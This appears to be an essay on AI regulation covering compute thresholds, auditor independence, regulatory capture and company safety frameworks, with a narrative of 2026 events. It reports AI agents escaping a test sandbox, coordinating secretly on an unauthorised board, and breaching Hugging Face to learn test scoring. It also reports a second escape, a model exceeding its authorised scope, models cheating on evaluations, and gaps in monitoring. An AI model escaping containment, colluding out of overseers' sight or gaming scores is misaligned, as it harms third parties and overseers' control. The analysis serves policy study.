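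Heavier use of a model takes very little computation compared with training. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each word fragment it produces. At a million fragments per attempt, 100 attempts take 2 × 10^19 FLOP, one 500,000th of the EU threshold. None of this computation counts towards the threshold. The Commission's guidelines count computation that contributes to changing the model's parameters, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

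The Commission could designate Model B if it knew about the model. The provider would have to notify the Commission if Model B had high-impact capabilities, regardless of its training compute, but might discover those capabilities only by running tests. A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties therefore has a reason not to test thoroughly when its model falls below the compute threshold.

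A threshold can also cover harmless models. If Model A is one, its provider has to pay for testing and security that protect nobody. How many such errors to accept depends on what the duties cost and how much harm they prevent. If they cost €5 million per model and would prevent half the damage from a €1 billion disaster, they are worth imposing on any model with more than a 1% chance of causing such a disaster. If they cost €50 million, the chance has to exceed 10%. A light duty such as notification can therefore justify a much lower threshold than compulsory testing, which makes a single threshold for every duty hard to defend. A provider's right to contest the presumption also supports a lower threshold, because it makes wrongly including a model easier to correct than wrongly leaving one out.

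Both kinds of error grow if the threshold stays fixed. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts improvements in training efficiency at about 400% a year. If that means a fivefold gain, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP now will take 2 × 10^24 in a year and 4 × 10^23 in two, so a growing number of dangerous models will fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, as Ball points out, the compute used to train ordinary models rises above it, and the rules start to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

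### Staying just below the line

Developers also adjust their training runs in response to the threshold. Suppose a developer's profit rises by €30 million each time it doubles its training compute, and crossing 10^25 FLOP brings duties that cost €20 million. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would lose only about €8 million by stopping at the threshold, so it would stop there. Developers planning runs of up to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would do the same. Their models would be slightly weaker than planned, but they would avoid the required tests and incident reports. If the regulator raised the cost of the duties to €40 million, developers would cut back planned runs of up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

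Some of the guidelines are meant to limit this kind of avoidance. A smaller variant of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one met the test, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This stops a company from treating the smaller version as an unrelated model.

A firm that modifies another firm's model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the model has systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The larger the original model, the more compute another firm can add without becoming a provider. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that is just under 10^25, nearly enough to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold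 on its own. The original developer keeps its duties but may never see what the other firm did. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the same division of responsibility made upstream safety fragile.

### Regulating the company

Ball argues that the model is the wrong thing to regulate. Developers update their models almost weekly, so it is often unclear when one model ends and another begins. "Reasoning" models gain much of their ability from additional training after the main run, so thresholds written before they appeared would have missed some of the most advanced systems. If models eventually learn continuously while in use, there may be no finished model to measure.

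He would regulate the frontier company instead. The rules could then cover its research practices, its security and all its models, including those it uses only internally. In the example above, a company that owned both models would have duties for Model B because it had also built Model A. It would gain nothing by keeping one model just below the threshold unless it could keep every model there.

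A company-based rule still needs a test for which companies it covers, and every measure has flaws. A revenue threshold misses well-funded start-ups. A threshold based on compute spending catches them, but may also catch a firm that runs very many harmless small models. The US state laws combine model-based and company-based tests, using one model's compute to identify a frontier developer and revenue to decide how extensive its obligations are. Probably the best argument for Ball's approach is that a company changes more slowly than its products, which gives a regulator time to get to know it, though the regulator may also become too close to the company as a result.

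### Private auditors approved by the state

If public agencies can't hire enough experts or update their rules fast enough, they could approve private bodies to check AI developers. Ball proposes that developers be able to opt in to oversight by such a body. A developer that met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. The government would approve several bodies, which could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, proposed a similar plan, with the state's attorney general approving the bodies.

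Private auditing is appealing because auditors can pay staff more than a government agency can and change their tests without waiting for a legislature. They could also pass safety information between developers, who have difficulty sharing it directly because of competition law.

An opt-in scheme that offers liability protection appeals most to the developers with the riskiest models. Suppose certification costs $20 million and removes all liability for misuse. A developer that expects $5 million in claims will stay out, while one that expects $50 million will join. This is a good result if the auditor makes those who join safer, but a lenient auditor would leave them with less reason to be careful than they had before. Compulsory audits like those in Illinois avoid this selection problem, though they still need honest auditors.

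California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, grew out of a 2025 bill to create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to identify AI auditors and complain about them, but it does much less to reduce their dependence on their clients.

### Auditors who want to keep their clients

Vehicle emissions testing shows how serious that dependence can be. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied tests in New York State, which licensed private garages carry out. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time, so competition pushed garages to give some drivers the pass they wanted.

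Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), from a commission set up by Congress, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so leniency doesn't explain all of the downgrades.

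The best evidence on how to fix this comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes how some plants were instead randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the plants to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

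Some of this would transfer to AI. A state could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, which would keep several auditing bodies in business without letting developers choose the most lenient. This would remove some of the competition Ball wants, because developers could no longer reward an auditor for being cheaper or quicker. Repeating the measurements is harder for AI. A technician can measure the smoke from the same chimney again, but two competent, honest teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

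The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. Suppose an auditor has n clients of equal value and loses any client it fails. If the state catches it passing a bad system, it loses its approval and therefore all its clients. Passing a bad system keeps one client but risks all n, so honesty is more profitable only if the chance of being caught is above 1/n. A garage with 1,000 customers therefore needs very little supervision, but for an auditor with four AI developers as clients, the state must catch more than one in four false passes.

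### Capture

The state can do that only if it is willing and able to check the auditors. Regulatory capture is the tendency of an agency to serve the industry it is meant to control. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. An industry has a lot at stake in each rule, while individual members of the public usually have too little at stake to follow the details.

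Capture is more likely in AI partly because a few companies employ most of the specialists. An agency or auditor has to recruit from the firms it will examine, and its staff may hope to go back to them. The Commission's preference for dialogue helps it learn how systems work, but it also means officials spend much of their time with the companies. Nothing in the public record shows that this has made the Commission lenient.

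Delegation can make regulatory capture harder to see. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had the expertise. After two crashes killed 346 people, a House committee in 2020 criticised Boeing's lack of openness and the regulator's "grossly insufficient oversight". Independent auditors would have fewer conflicts of interest than a manufacturer's own staff, but an agency that hands over its technical work loses practice at it and may then be unable to tell when an auditor is wrong. A state that approves private auditors therefore still needs enough testers of its own to repeat a fair share of the audits.

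## Company thresholds: safety frameworks and the events of 2026

Until states have enough testers of their own, AI developers will mostly judge for themselves when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. They explain how they will do this in safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. Brokers, accountants and nuclear power operators have also policed themselves, often under threat of government intervention, and economists have studied how much difference that threat makes.

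### Self-regulation under threat

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an industry body that investigates its own members for cheating customers.

1. The industry body chooses how often to investigate.
2. The government sees this rate and may add investigations of its own, which cost more because it knows less about the industry.
3. Customers decide whether to hire a member and on what terms.
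4. Members report their results, and investigators check some of the reports and fine any cheats.

Without the threat of government intervention, the body investigates too rarely. Its members like lax enforcement because customers who can't rely on fines have to pay them extra to stay honest. If the government is ready to step in, the body investigates just enough that the government has no reason to add investigations of its own. The body prefers this because customers bear the cost of investigations, and the higher cost of government ones drives some customers away.

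*Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) assigns numerical values to the model. An investment has a 25% chance of returning 200 and otherwise returns 20. When it returns 200, a dishonest agent can report 20 and keep the other 180. An investigation costs the industry body 10 and the government 40. Each side has three choices.

| Industry body investigates | Government's best response | Industry's payoff with that response | Industry's payoff with no response |
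|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of cases | Add 67% | 8 | 10 |
| 32% | Add 32% | 10 | 17 |
| 67% | Add nothing | 11 | 11 |

A body that expects no response investigates 32% of cases, and customers get a payoff of 7. If it is sure of a response, it investigates 67%, and their payoff rises to 13.

The threat has to be very credible to have this effect. Suppose the body thinks the government will respond with probability q. Investigating 32% of cases then gives it 17 − 7q on average, while investigating 67% gives it 11 for certain, so it chooses the higher rate only if q is above 6/7, or about 86%. If it thinks a response is 80% likely, it behaves as if there were no threat, though a body with more than three choices might adjust more gradually. When the investment pays 200 half the time, lax enforcement is worth more to the industry, and the required probability rises to about 95%.

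A government that demands less of the industry can rely on a weaker threat. If the government's investigations cost 55 instead of 40, the industry needs to investigate only 54% of cases to keep the government out, and it does so once q is above 38%. But the government then gains almost nothing by responding to a lax industry, so the industry has reason to doubt that it would respond.

Van Koten and Ortmann tested the model on 168 people in Prague, who played the industry body or the government for ten rounds. By the last few rounds, 50–60% of pairs made the predicted choices, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. Van Koten and Ortmann consider the theory confirmed, which seems to overstate the result. The people playing the government chose their best response over 90% of the time by the end, so most of the mistakes came from the industry side, where players had to think one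 move ahead. The experiment also didn't test the main source of doubt in politics, which is whether the government will carry out its threat, because nothing discouraged the government players from doing so.

This model assumes a single industry body, but frontier AI has none. Each developer writes its own framework, so one that raises its standards bears the whole burden of forestalling a law, while its rivals share the benefit. Even a credible threat of legislation may therefore achieve less than the model predicts. An industry's own investigations can also crowd out the penalties that customers impose by avoiding firms with a bad reputation, as DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) found in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*.

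### Who measures and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

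Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold, and relies less on fixed lists of safeguards. One such argument is that the developer's models do not make small groups much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | AI that could replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times their cost | AI that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
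| Who measures | Company staff | Company staff |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for a review. The people who judge whether the first two conditions hold are mostly company insiders. Anthropic has also redefined the research threshold twice in 2026, in April and July. The July version specifies that a model has not crossed it if AI progress is steady overall, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's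 help. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. But it also means that the requirement for outside review depends heavily on wording the company can change.

California can hold developers to their published frameworks. Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate compliance document, so the state can presumably enforce that document but may not be able to enforce this more ambitious policy.

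### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a capability level before the matching safeguards were ready. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed this promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Those safeguards include security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, which a RAND report had described as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own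 AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition".

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. This resembles the pledges that take effect only when both sides make them, except that nobody outside the company can punish a breach.

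The promise doesn't cover a close race against careless rivals, the situation that is most dangerous in the race models. Anthropic says it may pause in that case too, and would strongly consider it, but doesn't commit to pausing. It also admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The earlier speed-and-safety example gives a reason to doubt this. With two identical firms, the risk of catastrophe was 22.1%. If one stopped completely, the other would have less reason to rush and would spend less on speed, lowering the risk to 17.4%. The firm that paused would expect to lose 8 instead of gaining 11.6, so it might still refuse to pause out of self-interest. For a pause to make the world less safe, the remaining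 firm would have to be much more reckless than the one that stopped. Anthropic may believe that about some of its rivals, but outsiders cannot easily check.

Opinions differ on how much the revision matters. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguards. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now regard all such promises as worthless. Anthropic says the old pledge sped up its work on filters against weapons-related requests, which it switched on in May 2025. But the company withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels at which it would have been hardest to keep, so it was never a commitment in the game-theoretic sense.

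### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. The agents had been taking a hacking test inside what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. It reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

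In the inspection game, the firm knew what it had done and the regulator didn't, but in this case OpenAI didn't know either. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI built the new system knowing what had happened, so the replay is a weaker test than a new incident would be.

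### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's next model, Astra, had no part in the breach. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

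On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Two days later OpenAI began a limited release of Astra and reserved the most advanced cyber tools for a small group of testers.

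The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as slowing development, as the framework required. Whether it counts as a halt depends on when the rule began to apply. On 7 August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. When it confirmed the rating 25 days later, it announced in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly rated Astra Critical while officially considering its safeguards inadequate.

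OpenAI's evidence for those safeguards is encouraging but limited. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick has an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tries ten has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and other filters might catch what the model lets through. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that those filters might also block harmless work.

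OpenAI also recreated some of the conditions that led to the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. But good behaviour in one version is weak evidence about the next. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its scope.

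### What prompted each step

| Step by OpenAI | When (2026) | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Paused research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | July | The Hugging Face breach |
| Published its warning about Astra and paused some work on it | 7 August | Its own tests |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Announced 18 August | The breach, and evidence about Astra |
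| Limited access to Astra's cyber tools | September | Its own rating of the model |
| Halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | From 20 September | A second escape, which its monitors caught |
| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Its own tests, after both escapes |

In the second escape, a model in training used a network configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a halt followed and that OpenAI can now stop the output of a research run within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes further changes, including training frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before each new stage.

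Most of the expensive changes followed a breach. The Astra warning and the limits on its cyber tools come closest to being unprompted, since OpenAI had written the threshold long before and no regulator had asked it to act. But the warning came only 18 days after the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and nobody can know how strictly it would have interpreted its own tests without that attack. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is also good evidence that a firm will sometimes give up revenue for safety, although a model that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product.

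### One model, three measurements

Firms can tie safeguards to capability only if they can measure it. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's staff estimate it by giving the model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The lowest figure must come from counting these runs as failures and the highest from counting them as successes, with other treatments in between. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. A duty that began at 40 hours would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol under two of the three estimates. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours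 unreliable with its current tasks, so only the lowest figure is within the range it trusts.

More careful scoring won't fully solve this, because cheating is partly a capability. A model that breaks into the scoring system instead of writing the requested program has failed the task but shown a skill that matters more for security than the program does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently doing something similar. A company that scores all cheating as failure will give a low score to a model that may be unusually dangerous.

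Anthropic has a similar problem with biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

When measurements are this uncertain, a threshold's effect depends heavily on whether the developer acts on possible danger or waits for proof. OpenAI tightened its controls when it could not rule out danger, and Anthropic says it has done the same. Both choices were cautious, but a less careful or more desperate developer with the same test results could wait for proof and carry on as before without technically breaking its framework.

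### The promises of September

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, an industry regulates itself to avoid government regulation, so it would not ask for such rules. The race models explain the request better, because a law would restrain OpenAI's rivals too. Congress had not passed such a law by the end of November.

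Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised the same. Before a release, embedded evaluators could see tests that a company might leave out of a report. Their value depends on whether they may publish what they find and whether the company can dismiss them. It is unclear whether any had started work at either company by early December.

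On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

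Some of the accord's provisions add little to existing practice. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee, and Anthropic's policy already provided for an outside check, about once a year, on whether the company follows its own procedures. The external auditor could change more, but the companies would choose their own, and there is little public evidence yet that the signatories have appointed auditors under the accord. The clearest evidence of changes being carried out concerns OpenAI's own measures, such as the pauses and the new monitoring, and most of that evidence comes from OpenAI.

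### The case for letting firms lead, and against it

Firms learn about their own models before outsiders do. OpenAI published its warning about Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion, when no outsider could have tested the model without the company's help. The European Commission asked its questions about the escaped agents on 6 November, almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face. A company can also stop a training run faster than an agency can intervene.

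Firms also already run much of the technology that a regulator would need. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways of governing AI models in use and found that 15 rely on technology that major providers already operate, but these are adequate only if the company running the model cooperates.

The July breach weakens the argument from knowledge. OpenAI had better access to its agents than anyone else, but learned of the attack only after the victim announced it. Access gives a firm useful knowledge only where it chooses to monitor its agents, which is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

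Competition makes it harder to keep using computing power for monitoring. If the 20% saving from skipping monitoring made a rival 1.2 times as fast, skipping it would spread in the two-developer race of Han and colleagues unless it carried more than a 72% risk of losing everything. That overstates the pressure, since computing power is only one limit on a developer's speed. But OpenAI can lower its monitoring standard as freely as it raised it, and Anthropic has already said it will not promise to wait while competitors go ahead.
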